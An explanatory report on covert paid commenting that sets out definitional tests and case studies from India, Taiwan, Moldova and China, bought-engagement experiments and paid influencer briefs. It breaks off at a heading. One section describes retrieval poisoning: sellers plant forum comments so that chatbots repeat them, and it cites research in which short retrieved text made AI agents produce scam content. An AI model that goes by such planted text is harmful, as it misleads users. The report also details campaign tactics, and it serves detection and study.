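# Covert paid commenting on ordinary accounts: how it is done and how it can be detected

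## What covert paid commenting is

Covert paid commenting means paying people to post chosen messages online from ordinary-looking accounts without disclosing the payment to readers. Companies use it to praise a product or discredit a rival's, and political parties and states use it to make a candidate or policy look popular. It is a form of astroturfing, which presents organised, sponsored activity as the spontaneous opinion of independent people.

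The client is the person or organisation that pays for the campaign and gains from it. The client often hires an agency, a firm or team that organises the posting. The agency instructs the paid commenters, people who post on a chosen topic for money or another reward without disclosing it. The brief is their written instructions on what to say, where and when. *Serf and Turf* (2011), a paper on campaigns that hire crowds of online workers, describes much the same chain, in which a customer pays an agent who finds, manages and pays the workers.

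### Three tests

Researchers' definitions of astroturfing focus on the hidden organiser. Schoch, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world*, define the political kind as centrally coordinated campaigns whose participants pretend to be ordinary citizens acting independently. The accounts may or may not be automated, and the messages may or may not be false. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) locates the deception in the "who" and the "why" of a message, because readers believe that many people are independently giving their honest opinions when a single actor may be behind them all.

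For paid commenting in particular, three tests follow from this.

1. Someone pays. The reward may be money, but a job, free goods or a political favour also counts.
2. Someone other than the poster sets the message. This can mean a text to paste, or only a topic and a line to take.
3. The audience does not know about the arrangement.

A case has to meet all three conditions. Without payment, the posters are volunteers. If nobody else sets the message, a salaried person is expressing their own view. If readers know about the arrangement, the post is advertising or official communication. Accurate comments can also qualify. If a client buys twenty true comments about a good restaurant, readers will still think they come from twenty satisfied diners rather than one interested party.

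### Four arrangements

Campaigns differ in whose account carries the message and who, or what, does the posting. The people in the following examples are invented.

Irena, a school secretary, has had the same Facebook account for eleven years and has used it to share holiday photographs, look for a lost cat and argue about parking. An agency offers her a small fee for each comment in favour of a planned shopping centre and sends her the arguments every Monday. She posts them in her town's group under her own name, using an account she already had for her own purposes before anyone paid her.

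Daniel works at an agency and runs eight accounts by hand, each under an invented identity. One is supposedly a retired bus driver and another a young mother. The bus driver complains about his bank's fees, the mother sympathises, and both then recommend the bank that is Daniel's client.

An aged account is one that is sold or rented because its old registration date and past activity make it look credible. For example, a teenager might register an account in 2013, write several hundred posts about a football club and lose interest. Years later, a dealer might sell the login to an agency, which uses it to defend a mining company.

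A supplement maker's contractor sets up software that searches a forum for complaints about back pain. A language model writes a sympathetic reply that mentions the supplement, and the software posts it. The account is a bot because no person does the posting. A bot can also repost a fixed text without using a language model.

These arrangements overlap, because an agency can hand an aged account either to an employee or to a program. In November 2026, shortly before Taiwan's local elections, SETN's *抓到！中國出手介選／中、俄逾兩千帳號滲透 國安揪網軍操縱輿論痕跡* (2026), a report on a Taiwanese broadcaster's news site, described security officials' findings about more than 2,000 Threads accounts. According to the officials, the accounts had earlier posted about daily life, group buying, fortune-telling or sport, then switched abruptly to long political posts that looked scheduled. The officials linked the accounts to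 China and Russia. Both the count and the attribution are the officials' own.

Irena's account is the hardest of the four to tell from an ordinary one because its name, friends and history are all genuine, and only the reason for some of the comments is hidden. An aged account also has a genuine past, but it is someone else's, and the transfer may leave a visible break. Daniel has to invent a past for each of his characters, which is easy to sustain in a single thread but laborious over several years. Bots used to be recognisable by their wording, but language models have largely removed that clue. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* noted in 2023 that such models make it cheap to produce messages that appear to come from a wide range of people, and cited a study in which US state legislators could not tell machine-written emails from human ones. The remaining differences between hired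 people and bots are mostly in behaviour.

### Where the boundary runs

Labelled advertising fails the third test because an influencer who marks a post as paid has disclosed the payment to the audience. Consumer law in many countries requires this disclosure.

Volunteers who share talking points are harder to classify, since their activity can look identical to a bought campaign. For *Trend Alert* (2021), Jakesch, Garimella and colleagues joined more than 600 public WhatsApp groups that supported India's governing Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) before the 2019 general election. They found 75 campaigns to push a hashtag onto Twitter's list of trending topics. In one of them, an organiser told a group of 250 members to start tweeting at 9 a.m. on 19 March and linked to a document with 100 ready-made tweets. By 9:05, 68 users had posted almost 500 tweets using these templates. The hashtag trended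 across India and stayed on the list for eight hours. The researchers found evidence that the party's social media department ran the campaigns from the background.

Someone else had set the message, and onlookers on Twitter could not see the organiser, but the participants were not paid. Participation was largely voluntary, and Jakesch and colleagues regard at least the occasional participants as genuine supporters, unlike people who post for a wage. They describe the result as astroturfing with genuine support. It would therefore be wrong to call the participants paid commenters, though whether a party should campaign this way is a fair question.

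The definition also excludes employees who say whom they work for, but it may include those who don't, depending on the second test. In 2022 the Taipei city government investigated 12 accounts on PTT, a Taiwanese forum often compared to Reddit, after critics called them a "cyber-army" for Mayor Ko Wen-je. According to Hioe (2022), four city employees reportedly ran ten of the accounts, and the city could not trace the other two. Other users did not know that these people drew a public salary. Whether the definition covers them depends on whether a superior told them what to write or they were defending their employer on their own initiative, and knowing who owned the accounts is not enough to determine that.

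The most instructive hard case is the sincere supporter who also takes money. In early 2020 Michael Bloomberg's campaign for the US presidency set out to hire 500 "deputy digital organizers" at $2,500 a month, with posting on their own social media accounts as part of the job. The campaign compared this, as Fortune (2020) reported, to knocking on doors. Many of those who took the job may well have liked the candidate. Payment is beyond dispute here, but the other two tests give mixed results:

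- On who set the message, the campaign said, according to Frenkel and Alba of *The New York Times*, that it was paying people to publish content of their own choice. Yet the Columbia Journalism Review described 70 accounts that Twitter suspended for posting identical messages.
- On disclosure, a spokeswoman told CNN (2020) that the campaign asked all its organisers to identify themselves as working for it. Asking is not the same as doing, so the answer can differ from one organiser to the next.

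The platforms also disagreed. Twitter's rules on manipulation, as quoted in the Deccan Herald, covered compensating others for artificial amplification "even if the people involved use only one account". Facebook allowed such posts if they were labelled as advertising.

Under the three tests, an organiser who named the campaign in her profile was doing open political work, while a colleague who pasted the campaign's text without disclosing the connection was a paid commenter, however strongly he believed it. The tests do not depend on sincerity, which no outsider can measure. The comparison with door-knocking holds only if the neighbour knows that the caller comes from the campaign.

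### The word and its relatives

The practice is older than social media. In 1985 the US senator Lloyd Bentsen received a great many cards and letters promoting the interests of the insurance industry. He remarked that a Texan could tell grass roots from AstroTurf, a brand of artificial grass, and people began using the brand name for such campaigns. By 2010 researchers were applying the term to Twitter. *Detecting and Tracking the Spread of Astroturf Memes in Microblog Streams* (2010) recounts a case in which somebody used nine fake accounts to send a link to selected users. Within hours many of those users had shared the link, and it appeared in Google's real-time search results.

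In China, covert paid commenting grew into an industry known as *wangluo shuijun*, usually translated as "internet water army", because it can flood a site with posts. Water armies work mainly for companies and celebrities. By 2010, Chinese state television was listing their services: promoting a product or a person, slandering a competitor, and getting unfavourable posts deleted. Chinese speakers call commentators who work for the state the "50 Cent Party", after the half yuan they supposedly earn per post.

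Indonesians use the word "buzzers" for people who repeat a message until the opinion appears common. Scholars disagree about whether the word covers only people who run invented identities or also influencers who post under their own names. The mocking spelling *buzzeRp*, which contains Rp, the abbreviation for the rupiah, refers to those who do it for cash, but some scholars also count as buzzers people who act for a position, for a patron or out of conviction. By the tests above, a buzzer who expects a job in the administration is a paid commenter, while one who acts from conviction alone is a volunteer.

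### "1450": the accusation as a weapon

The Taiwanese label "1450" shows how easily a term for paid commenters can be applied to people whether or not they are paid. In February 2019 the Council of Agriculture, a ministry in the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) government, invited bids for a contract to counter false information about farming. The budget was NT$14.5 million, or 1,450 units of ten thousand in Chinese notation. Critics suspected that taxpayers were funding a troll army, and "1450" became a name for anyone supposedly paid to post for the DPP.

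Taiwan's government watchdog, the Control Yuan, reported in May 2020 that a marketing firm had won the Council of Agriculture's contract for NT$10.08 million and placed four staff at the council. The team made 190 images and videos and published 205 posts on six forums. The Control Yuan criticized the council for spreading its publicity spending across other budget items, where the legislature and the public could not easily supervise it. But it cited a legislative resolution stating that the forum posts went out under the council's name, with a single ID on each platform. The council's final account of the work, *108 年加強農業訊息因應對策計畫全案服務項目執行說明*, gives the username as the agricultural information response team. It also reports that at first nearly all forum users doubted that the account was official, and about seven in ten worried that the government was monitoring the forums.

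So the contract that gave the label its name fails the third test. Much of this evidence comes from the council's account of its own work, although the Control Yuan reproduced screenshots of the posts. The evidence also doesn't clear the DPP's supporters of other allegations. According to the Taiwan FactCheck Center, prosecutors charged Slow Yang, a YouTuber and prominent DPP supporter, with hiring internet trolls to criticise a diplomat's office. In 2022 a Taipei court found Yang guilty of funding that effort.

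People also made the accusation without evidence. In 2023 the Chinese embassy in France called a *Le Monde* journalist "1450" over an article about floods near Beijing. In October 2026 a city councillor from the small New Party suggested that several pages were promoting the DPP's candidate for mayor of Taipei at the same time because of money and an internet army. A security expert in SETN's *新聞幕後／藍營控沈伯洋買網軍 資安專家揭真相* (2026) traced the pages instead to a content farm in the Chinese province of Hebei that makes its money from traffic.

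DPP politicians make the same charge. The Taipei Times (2023) reports that DPP lawmakers accused members of the opposition Kuomintang of directing two media companies to run online campaigns against the government. SETN's *對手網軍慘翻車！攻擊蘇巧慧卻誤貼原始碼 蘇巧慧籲回歸正面選戰* (2026) reports that a DPP candidate complained of attacks by a large internet army after users noticed stray source code in a hostile post. She said it was for her opponent to say whether he had one. The label "internet army" can cover bots as well as people. *Three Charged With Using 'Internet Army' To Smear Political Candidate* (Wu and Gorin, 2024) reports on three men accused of running fake accounts with bots.

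Chang Yueh-han, a professor at Shih Hsin University, objected to the loose use of "cyberarmy" in the Taipei Times (2022). Chang was responding to a case in which a PTT user had accused an internet celebrity of belonging to a cyberarmy, and the user turned out to be a department head in Taipei's city administration. Mayor Ko, who often used the word against his own critics, now faced it himself. Chang argued that most people who join an online pile-on are unpaid and just venting, and that calling them an army weakens a term needed for the professionals. Chang also said that real cyberarmies are rare, but gave no count. The argument about the word holds whether or not they are rare, because the label lets a politician dismiss critics without answering them, and the critics have no simple way to prove that nobody paid them.

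### Four questions, in order

An accusation is at most a reason to start looking. An investigator can then take four questions in turn.

1. Is a person posting? If software does the posting, there is no hired commenter behind the individual comments, though there may still be a client.
2. Is the account's behaviour unusual? The standard has to be other people with similar interests and habits. Schoch and colleagues found that astroturfing accounts post mostly in office hours, but they point out that plenty of innocent accounts do too.
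3. Is the account acting with others? Schoch and colleagues consider coordination within a group more telling than anything suspicious about one account.
4. Who pays? The Indian volunteers posted the same words at the same hour, and an investigator who stopped at the third question would have taken them for hired hands. Only evidence about money, or about another reward, can answer the fourth.

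## How hired commenters are recruited, instructed and paid

Before Moldova's parliamentary election of 28 September 2025, reporters went undercover in a network of paid commenters and followed its work from the first phone call to payday. The organisers called the network InfoLeader (*InfoLider*) and recruited among supporters of Ilan Shor, a Moldovan oligarch who controls the Victory political bloc and is hiding in Russia from a fifteen-year prison sentence. Their main target was the governing Party of Action and Solidarity (PAS), which wants Moldova to join the European Union.

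Two reporters from the newspaper Ziarul de Gardă spent the longest inside the network. *Kremlin’s Digital Army* (2025) covers Natalia Zaharescu's time there, from November 2024 to March 2025, and *Kremlin’s Digital Army (II)* follows Măriuța Nistor, who joined in April 2025 and stayed until shortly before the vote. The BBC also sent in a reporter, and Radio Moldova's *Russia-funded network bribing Moldovans in election interference plot, BBC finds* summarises the findings. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), an American research group, then measured the network from outside, and its *Paid to post* links the accounts the BBC found to the same operation.

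### Recruitment and promotion

Shor had offered money for political work before. DFRLab's *Malign interference in Moldova ahead of presidential election and European referendum* (2024) describes a Telegram chatbot that he launched in September 2024 to recruit opponents of EU membership. Its greeting included a promise of 500 lei, about $28, just for registering. InfoLeader's organisers instead trained people first, without promising a wage, and then offered paid work only to those they picked.

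On 7 November 2024 the Victory bloc's office phoned Zaharescu and invited her to a free course on social networks. She was on its list under an invented name because she had infiltrated Shor's organisation earlier that year, and her number was still there even though her newspaper had already made the alias public. Nistor (2026), in *„Tanti Raia” și alți doi protagoniști ai investigației „În Slujba Moscovei”, condamnați*, reports that a court has since given three people from that earlier investigation suspended sentences for electoral corruption, not for paid posting.

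The first training group had 55 members when Zaharescu joined. A second, which opened in December, grew to about 500, and the fourth, in spring 2025, had 260. Late in January a trainer announced a new project for those who had done their practical tasks honestly and well, and on 5 February a caller invited Zaharescu to join it. Selection was looser than the trainer suggested, since Nistor listened to every training call but did none of the tasks and still received an invitation in May. A supervisor, or "curator" as the network called them, later said that the team had phoned 12,000 activists and 10,000 sympathisers and ended up with just over 200 InfoLeaders, which would be about one in a hundred. These figures may be unreliable because he was trying to make his staff feel chosen.

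The trainees were posting what they were told to post well before anyone paid them a wage. For a New Year flash mob on TikTok, they filmed themselves dancing to an assigned tune and used assigned hashtags and slogans. The ten with the most views won iPhones. Most of these people were volunteers under the three tests.

### Training and invented identities

The trainers sent video tutorials during the day and held a group audio call on Telegram at about eight most evenings. They taught trainees how to win an audience on TikTok and Facebook, and advised them to target older people, who vote most, and play on their fears. They told trainees to open "work accounts" under pseudonyms and add some personal content to make them look genuine. A curator who used the name Adam wanted each person to have three expendable accounts.

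Many InfoLeader accounts were therefore alias accounts, in which a real Moldovan wrote or pasted posts under an invented identity. Nistor's character, Ludmila, introduced herself on Facebook as a young woman who was disappointed with traditional media and wanted to share honest news. The BBC found that some other accounts posed as news agencies. Because one person could run several accounts, the number of accounts does not reliably show how many people ran them.

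The training can be visible in an account's earliest posts. DFRLab compared two TikTok accounts and found that their early posts were nearly identical. Both accounts had posted the course's exercises in the order the trainers set them, starting with the New Year dance, then supporting a woman whom President Maia Sandu was suing, and then attacking the mayor of the capital, Chișinău.

### From brief to post

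On the morning of 14 January 2025, the trainees received a brief for supporting the woman in the lawsuit. It contained the exact text for Facebook, a video for TikTok, the hashtags and a link to Shor's Telegram channel. Dozens of similar or identical posts appeared that day. Adam later explained that the task was a test of how fast the team could react. Nine days after the first brief, the trainees received one against the mayor, with sample posts to alter slightly before publishing. In February, a trainer recommended using ChatGPT to rephrase texts so they would not be identical.

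Rewording only partly hides the coordination, because commenters working from the same brief still make the same claim about the same target. On the day after Romania's presidential election in May, for example, InfoLeaders had to write that the defeat of the candidate George Simion was more evidence of foreign interference.

Curators could also stagger when commenters received a topic. Mihail Alexandrovich, the curator for southern Moldova, said that some districts received a topic two or three days after others, so that commenters in the south would start the discussion and those in the north would keep it going. A search for accounts that post the same thing within the same hour would miss part of such a campaign.

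Commenters had to follow the brief even when they disagreed with it. When some trainees objected to attacking the mayor, Adam told them they were not "an enthusiasts' club" and had to carry out the task.

### Quotas and proof of posting

Each paid InfoLeader registered with a Telegram chatbot by giving a name, a phone number and links to their accounts. After every post, they sent the bot a link to it. Checkers approved or rejected each link, and the number of approved links determined the pay.

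A curator explained the pay scale to Nistor using a plan of 100 posts a month. Anyone who completed 81 to 100% of the plan would get 3,000 lei, and anyone who completed 61 to 80% would get 2,800. The minimum was 600 lei, for 30 to 40%. At the top rate, commenters earned roughly $2 a post. One task counted as three links because the commenter had to publish on TikTok, Facebook and Reels, Facebook's short-video format.

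A pay scale like this makes commenters post regularly. They received new tasks about every two days, and the curators wanted "personal" posts on the days between. Anyone who needed the full wage had to post almost daily, even with nothing to say.

The quota also discouraged posts about everyday life. In February the instructions asked for at least one post a week about a hobby, which made the invented person more believable. By July Mihail Alexandrovich was warning InfoLeaders that a meatball recipe would not count, because even a "personal" post needed a political, social or news angle. InfoLeaders paid per approved link had little reason to post anything else. Some padded their totals. Mihail Alexandrovich complained that one had kept reposting something from February and submitting it as new work.

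InfoLeaders could vary the text of their posts but had to copy the hashtags exactly, since the curators used them to follow the posts and measure their reach. According to DFRLab, curators admitted to misspelling hashtags to make the posts easier to track. Hardly anyone outside the network would use a misspelt tag, so a search for it brings up little besides the network's own posts.

### Payday and a new party

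The BBC's reporter was offered the same 3,000 lei a month, about $170. The curators paid through Promsvyazbank, a sanctioned Russian state bank, by transfer to Moldovan bank cards, or in cryptocurrency. Adam told recruits that the money came directly from Moscow.

Nistor chose to be paid in cryptocurrency. She received 70 USDT (digital tokens worth about a dollar each) for June, when the checkers approved 26 of her 29 links, and 60 USDT for July. Zaharescu was never paid, because the curators removed her from the group in March, a few days after she sent them her details. Ziarul de Gardă therefore has first-hand evidence of two payments. Its evidence of what others were paid comes from what curators and InfoLeaders said in chats and calls.

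The July wages came almost a month late. InfoLeaders complained in the chat, and one wrote that they no longer felt like working. In early September the curators stopped handing out tasks for about ten days, then started again once the money began to arrive. A shared pause in activity when wages are late distinguishes paid commenters from independent critics of a government.

On 13 September, two weeks before the vote, Mihail Alexandrovich announced that the network had "new friends" in Moldova Mare (Greater Moldova), a party led by Victoria Furtună. Those he selected to promote it had to delete everything about the Victory bloc from their accounts and stop attacking PAS. The others continued the attacks, and both groups received the same pay. Posts supporting Moldova Mare began the following week. Unpaid supporters who change parties rarely do so at the same time as a group of others and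 with their old posts deleted.

The curators said Moscow paid both before and after the switch to a new beneficiary. At an agency that works for several companies, a new client can also change the beneficiary. When Nistor asked Furtună why a paid network was supporting her, Furtună told Nistor to stop promoting PAS. The network's support does not prove that Furtună asked for it.

### The network in numbers

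DFRLab collected 28,708 posts from 253 accounts on TikTok, Facebook and Instagram. The posts had about 55 million views and 2.2 million likes. About 44% of them were from July to September, as the election approached. More than a quarter mentioned PAS and almost a fifth mentioned Sandu.

The campaign's posts drew 55 million views, an average of about 1,900 per post. That is about 23 views for each of Moldova's 2.4 million or so inhabitants. The total does not show how many Moldovans saw the campaign, because one person can account for many views and viewers may live anywhere. Part of the audience was the network itself, since the curators told InfoLeaders to like, share and comment on one another's posts.

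DFRLab had no payroll, so it chose the 253 accounts by how often and in what pattern they posted, and by how well their content matched the briefs that the reporters had seen. The accounts could therefore include unpaid sympathisers who repeated the slogans. Their similarity is also not independent evidence of coordination, because DFRLab chose them partly for being similar.

The figures show that the use of hashtags changed. The December flash mob had its own tags, and each appeared in 22 to 27 posts. Later the curators avoided coordinated tags, apparently to conceal the operation, and generic ones predominated. InfoLeaders used "Moldova" 13,000 times and "Chișinău" more than 6,000 times, counting the Romanian and Russian spellings together. Generic tags are useless for picking out a network's posts, but the curators didn't need tags for that because the chatbot already collected the links.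 They still used some pointed tags, and #PAS was the seventh most common tag.

### China's government commentators

The commentators of China's "50 Cent Party" also follow orders and report what they have posted, but they already draw a government salary and seldom attack anyone. King, Pan and Roberts (2017) studied them in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, using emails from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a district of nearly half a million people in Jiangxi province. An anonymous blogger had published the emails in December 2014.

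Commentators had emailed copies of their posts to the office to claim credit for finished assignments, much as InfoLeaders sent links to the chatbot. King and colleagues extracted 43,757 posts from these emails. Because the commentators had reported the posts themselves, the researchers did not have to guess from style whether the government had ordered them. Nobody knows how the emails leaked, but the researchers checked many names, phone numbers and accounts in them against outside sources and found that they were real.

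King and colleagues found no evidence of the rumoured fee per post that gave the group its name. More than 200 government agencies, including the tax bureau and the district court, supplied 99.3% of the posts. King and colleagues suppose that commenting was part of the employees' jobs or counted in their performance reviews. An official who posts on orders in a salaried job without telling readers still meets the three tests.

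Many of the commentators also used more credible accounts than the InfoLeaders did. King and colleagues found 498 active commentator accounts on Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site, and classed 202 of them as exclusive, meaning pseudonymous accounts that carried almost only government posts and advertising. The other 296 were ordinary accounts, which as far as the researchers could tell belonged to real people who also wrote about their children, sports teams and pop stars.

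Orders from senior officials affected when commentators opened accounts. Zhanggong's commentators opened an average of 7.7 accounts a month, but they opened 156 in February 2014, when President Xi Jinping called for better guidance of online opinion.

### How King and colleagues reached 448 million posts

King and colleagues estimated the national volume for 2013 by scaling up from the emails.

| Area | Calculation | Posts in a year |
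|---|---|---|
| Leaked emails | direct count | 30,215 |
| Zhanggong district | 30,215 × 1,031 ÷ 202 | 154,216 |
| Jiangxi province | 0.531 per internet user × 20.05 million users | 10.65 million |
| China | 0.7255 per internet user × 617.58 million users | 448 million |

To estimate how many posts the whole district's commentators had written, the researchers looked for exclusive accounts that the emails did not mention. They counted an account as exclusive if it had commented on or forwarded a post from the district government's Weibo page and had no more than ten followers. This brought the total to 1,031 accounts, about five times the 202 in the archive, so they assumed that the commentators had also written about five times as many posts as the archive contained. They then calculated the number of posts per internet user and applied that rate to the province and the country.

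The factor of five is fragile because it depends on the number of exclusive Weibo accounts, which carried only 1.57% of the leaked posts, but is applied to all the others. Zhanggong may also be unusual, since it lies in an early Communist base area with a strong revolutionary tradition.

Another oddity is that King and colleagues use about 20 million internet users to calculate Jiangxi's total, but divide that total by 14.68 million to get the rate for the country. The smaller number may allow for low internet use in the province, but using either number in both steps lowers the national total to about 328 million. They give no margin of error and invite others to adjust the assumptions, so it is safer to speak of hundreds of millions of posts than of 448 million.

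King and colleagues estimate that 212 million of the posts went to commercial sites, among roughly 80 billion posts by everyone. That is about one in 380. They give a ratio of one in 178, but this matches the full 448 million posts, which include comments on government websites.

### Distraction or argument

King and colleagues estimated that about 80% of all the leaked posts were cheerleading, such as tributes to revolutionary martyrs or "I love China", and that another 14% were praise or suggestions that did not reply to anyone. In a random sample of 200 leaked posts, they found none that argued a controversial point or taunted a foreign country. Most journalists and many scholars had believed that the commentators argued with the government's critics.

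The researchers also downloaded 167,977 posts directly from the 498 Weibo accounts, in case commentators had reported only their most cheerful work. Argument made up 6% of these posts. They then applied their rules for identifying exclusive accounts to a random sample of 100 other counties, where 64% of the posts they found were cheerleading and 4% were argument. This method may over-represent mild accounts because it starts with people who respond to a government's own page.

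To check their method, King and colleagues privately messaged account holders to ask whether they had experience of guiding public opinion or commenting online. Among the suspected commentators who replied, 59% said yes, compared with 57% of known commentators and 19% of a random sample of other users. The result supports the method, but King and colleagues kept the sample size confidential to protect the people involved, so readers cannot judge how precise the percentages are.

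The argument that the posts were meant to distract is based mainly on their timing. They came in bursts, some of which followed unrest. After riots in Shanshan, in the Xinjiang region, Zhanggong sent an email at 5:30 p.m. that described the events as terrorism. By 8 p.m. it had told the city that it had created hundreds of posts, on subjects such as local economic development and Xi's slogan, the "China Dream". King and colleagues reason that arguing with critics keeps people talking about a subject, whereas posting heavily about something else may draw attention away from a possible protest.

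The evidence that the commentators rarely argued is stronger than the evidence about why they avoided it. Only two of the eight large bursts of posts came straight after violence. The biggest, with more than 18,000 posts, came around Qingming, the festival when Chinese families honour their dead. King and colleagues point out that officials also fear protests at festivals and political meetings, but they accept that a propaganda office might praise martyrs on a memorial day out of routine. They did not measure whether the posts distracted anyone.

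Their results also give reason to be cautious about accusations of paid commenting. They examined 128 posts by people whom other users had accused of belonging to the 50 Cent Party. Of these posts, 65% argued or taunted, which Zhanggong's commentators almost never did, and only 5% were cheerleading.

This pattern may no longer hold. The emails end in November 2014, and the government has reportedly since outsourced some of this work to private companies. *Social Cybersecurity Chapter 13* (2020), a case study of messages about COVID-19, contrasts the positive style of the 50 Cent Party with a more aggressive approach on Twitter, which it connects with the foreign ministry official Zhao Lijian. The Threads accounts that Taiwanese officials linked to China and Russia in November 2026 had also turned to politics.

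Both examples concern audiences outside mainland China, though, and Zhao posted openly as an official. A government that fears protest at home has a reason to change the subject there but not abroad. Accounts on foreign platforms could therefore be aggressive while those on Weibo remain cheerful. To learn what domestic commentators write now, researchers would need a newer set of posts that the government is known to have ordered.

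## How companies and political groups buy posts through agencies

Zhanggong's officials posted as part of a salaried job. Companies and candidates for office seldom have a staff like that, so they buy posts in one of two markets. In the first, sellers supply comments, likes and followers from accounts they control. In the second, agencies pay people who already have an audience to post from their own accounts.

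### Ready-made comments

In the first market, a customer typically picks a platform on the seller's website, gives the address of a post and orders likes, comments, views or followers in fixed amounts. A more laborious service places a written comment in a chosen forum thread, from an aged account or one that the seller calls "real". A "real" account may belong to the person posting, but it may also be an alias run by a hired person, or just a profile with a photograph and some history, and the customer can hardly check which.

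The bulk trade is easier to study because researchers can place orders themselves. NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence (StratCom), a research centre in Riga, has done so since 2019 to test how platforms respond. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes the latest round, which ran from September to November 2025. The researchers opened 28 accounts on seven platforms, published 126 posts with no political content and bought engagement for them from a pool of ten sellers. The sellers delivered 17,553 comments, 37,814 likes, 16,025 shares and 27,653 views, using 30,011 different accounts.

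These accounts were bots, so the experiment shows what the cheapest kind of comment costs and how platforms treat it, but provides little evidence about hired people.

The clearest price comes from a side test, in which the researchers ran advertisements from purchased accounts and ordered comments underneath. They paid €121 and received 17,442 comments, or about 0.7 euro cents each. Delivery varied a great deal. Within three days Instagram showed more than three times as many comments as the researchers had ordered, YouTube and X showed about a fifth and a quarter of the order, Facebook less than 1% and TikTok none. (The report gives €252 as the cost of the main purchase and also of the advertising test. Only in the advertising test do the itemised costs add up to about that amount, so the main figure may be a slip.)

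A comment written to fit one thread takes more work than a bot comment. A person or program has to read the discussion and write a plausible reply, and the account needs enough history to get past the moderators. The Moldovan network paid its people roughly $2 for an approved post, about 250 times the price of a bot comment, and an agency would add its own margin. Language models are narrowing that gap. Cyabra, a company that contributed an analysis to the StratCom report, found that newer fake accounts use generated text and images to join existing conversations.

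### What the platforms removed

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues checked the engagement on each post for four weeks and looked for the accounts behind it after five.

| Platform | Price of one fake account, in euro cents | Accounts gone after five weeks | Fake engagement still online after four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 8.6 | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 0.8 | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 7.2 | 4% | 68% or 83% |
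| X | 1.3 | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 6.7 | 55% | 56% |
| VKontakte | 71.5 | 96% | 70% |
| Bluesky | 11.6 | 55% | 100% |

TikTok has two figures in the last column because the report's text and its table disagree.

On average, the platforms removed half of the accounts, compared with 13% in 2024. X and the Russian network VKontakte contributed much of that average. Bluesky deleted more than half of the accounts but none of their engagement, so likes and follows from deleted accounts could remain.

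Reporting fake accounts achieved less than the platforms' own systems did. When the researchers reported a sample of the accounts, no platform removed more than a quarter of them within five days, and X removed 2.5%. This was partly because the researchers sent their reports five weeks after the purchase, when the platforms had already deleted the accounts that were easiest to spot. TikTok also removed fake activity from a set of posts that the researchers sent it, but left similar activity on posts they had not sent.

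The same bots serve very different customers. They mostly promoted cryptocurrency scams and ordinary commerce, but some also followed Indian politicians, pages hostile to Argentina's president Javier Milei, or channels that celebrate Chinese missiles. An odd mixture of causes on one account can therefore result from a seller filling orders for several clients rather than from any one client's plan.

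Individual sellers do not seem to earn much. Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit, which traced some of the payments for StratCom, estimated that one seller in Russia took in about $265,000 in two years and one in Britain about $124,000. At the price from the advertising test, though, $265,000 would buy more than 30 million comments.

### Comments written for chatbots

A planted comment can now influence people who never read the thread, because chatbots may use it in their answers. When a chatbot searches the web to answer a question, it retrieves a few pages and writes its answer from passages in them. Forum threads are useful sources for this because, on many narrow subjects, they are the only place where people describe their own experience. A comment in the retrieved passages can influence the answer for everyone who asks a similar question, possibly for months.

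A chatbot may also repeat a comment's recommendation without its context, giving only a link that few people follow. In the thread itself, readers can open the commenter's profile and notice that the account recommends the same shop every week, or read the sceptical reply underneath. And if a thread has ten comments, a seller who adds three has written nearly a quarter of the evidence available there. For influencing chatbot answers, a few detailed, believable comments in the right threads may be worth more than thousands of likes.

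Moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit forum about supplements and experimental drugs, say companies are already covertly spamming the forum so that chatbots will pick up the posts. Marketers call this practice answer engine optimisation, after search engine optimisation, which aims to move a website up the search results. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the moderators accused sellers of hormone replacement therapy and of peptides, short chains of amino acids that some firms sell as grey-market treatments. In late May 2026 the moderators banned new posts about both subjects.

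The accusation comes from the moderators, who can see posts and accounts but not contracts. They also complained of an explosion of interest in peptides and of AI use on the forum, so some of the enthusiasts were surely unpaid, and the ban covered them too.

Research that Koebler reported two weeks later suggests that the peptide sellers could have changed chatbots' answers, though not that they did. In that research, 13 words of text retrieved from a site such as Reddit or Wikipedia could make AI agents produce spam or scam content "pretty consistently".

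### From a client's brief to a lifestyle video

In the second market, the client pays for a message from a particular person whom an audience trusts, and it reaches followers who were not looking for it.

Build American AI, a nonprofit, used this market in 2026 to influence what Americans think about artificial intelligence. It is one of several political groups with money from the technology industry. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* calls it a "dark-money" group, meaning one that can spend on politics without naming its donors, and connects it to Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and to the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The article is mainly about campaigns that apparently went through another firm, Urban Legend.

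*The Influence Machine*, a newsletter article on AI money in politics, describes a campaign that the magazine WIRED uncovered. In April 2026, a marketing agency called SM4 took a brief written by Build American AI to lifestyle influencers on TikTok and Instagram and offered them $5,000 for each video about China and AI. The brief included sample scripts about China stealing American jobs, one of which ended "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!" IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* also lists data privacy and national security among the suggested themes.

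SM4 sought creators with left-of-centre audiences, especially women who make videos about family and everyday life. When WIRED reporter Taylor Lorenz asked Build American AI for comment, a Republican operative replied. The videos were not to disclose the funding, so viewers would have had no reason to suspect a connection to the industry or the party.

Like the Moldovan briefs, this one supplies both the position to take and the words. The price is about 2,500 times higher, and the person posting has more freedom. A creator who has talked about school lunches for five years will put a script into her own words, if only to keep her followers, so comparing texts would probably reveal little. The brief itself is much better evidence, and it came to light because an agency that pitches to many creators has to show it to people who may refuse.

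In June 2026 the agency Activate HQ made a similar offer in Michigan, inviting Kendall Boyle, who has about 21,000 followers on TikTok, to make paid videos about the cost of living. *Political campaigns are quietly paying influencers to support candidates* (2026), a New York Times investigation reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that she asked who was paying and learned that it was Majority Forward, a group linked to a Democratic fundraising committee. The agency told her by email that the paid partnership label "will not be included in any posts" and that the group would not be mentioned. She turned the offer down, and her refusal exposed it. Majority Forward said that the email explained the federal election rules and that the group had followed them fully.

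### California's primary

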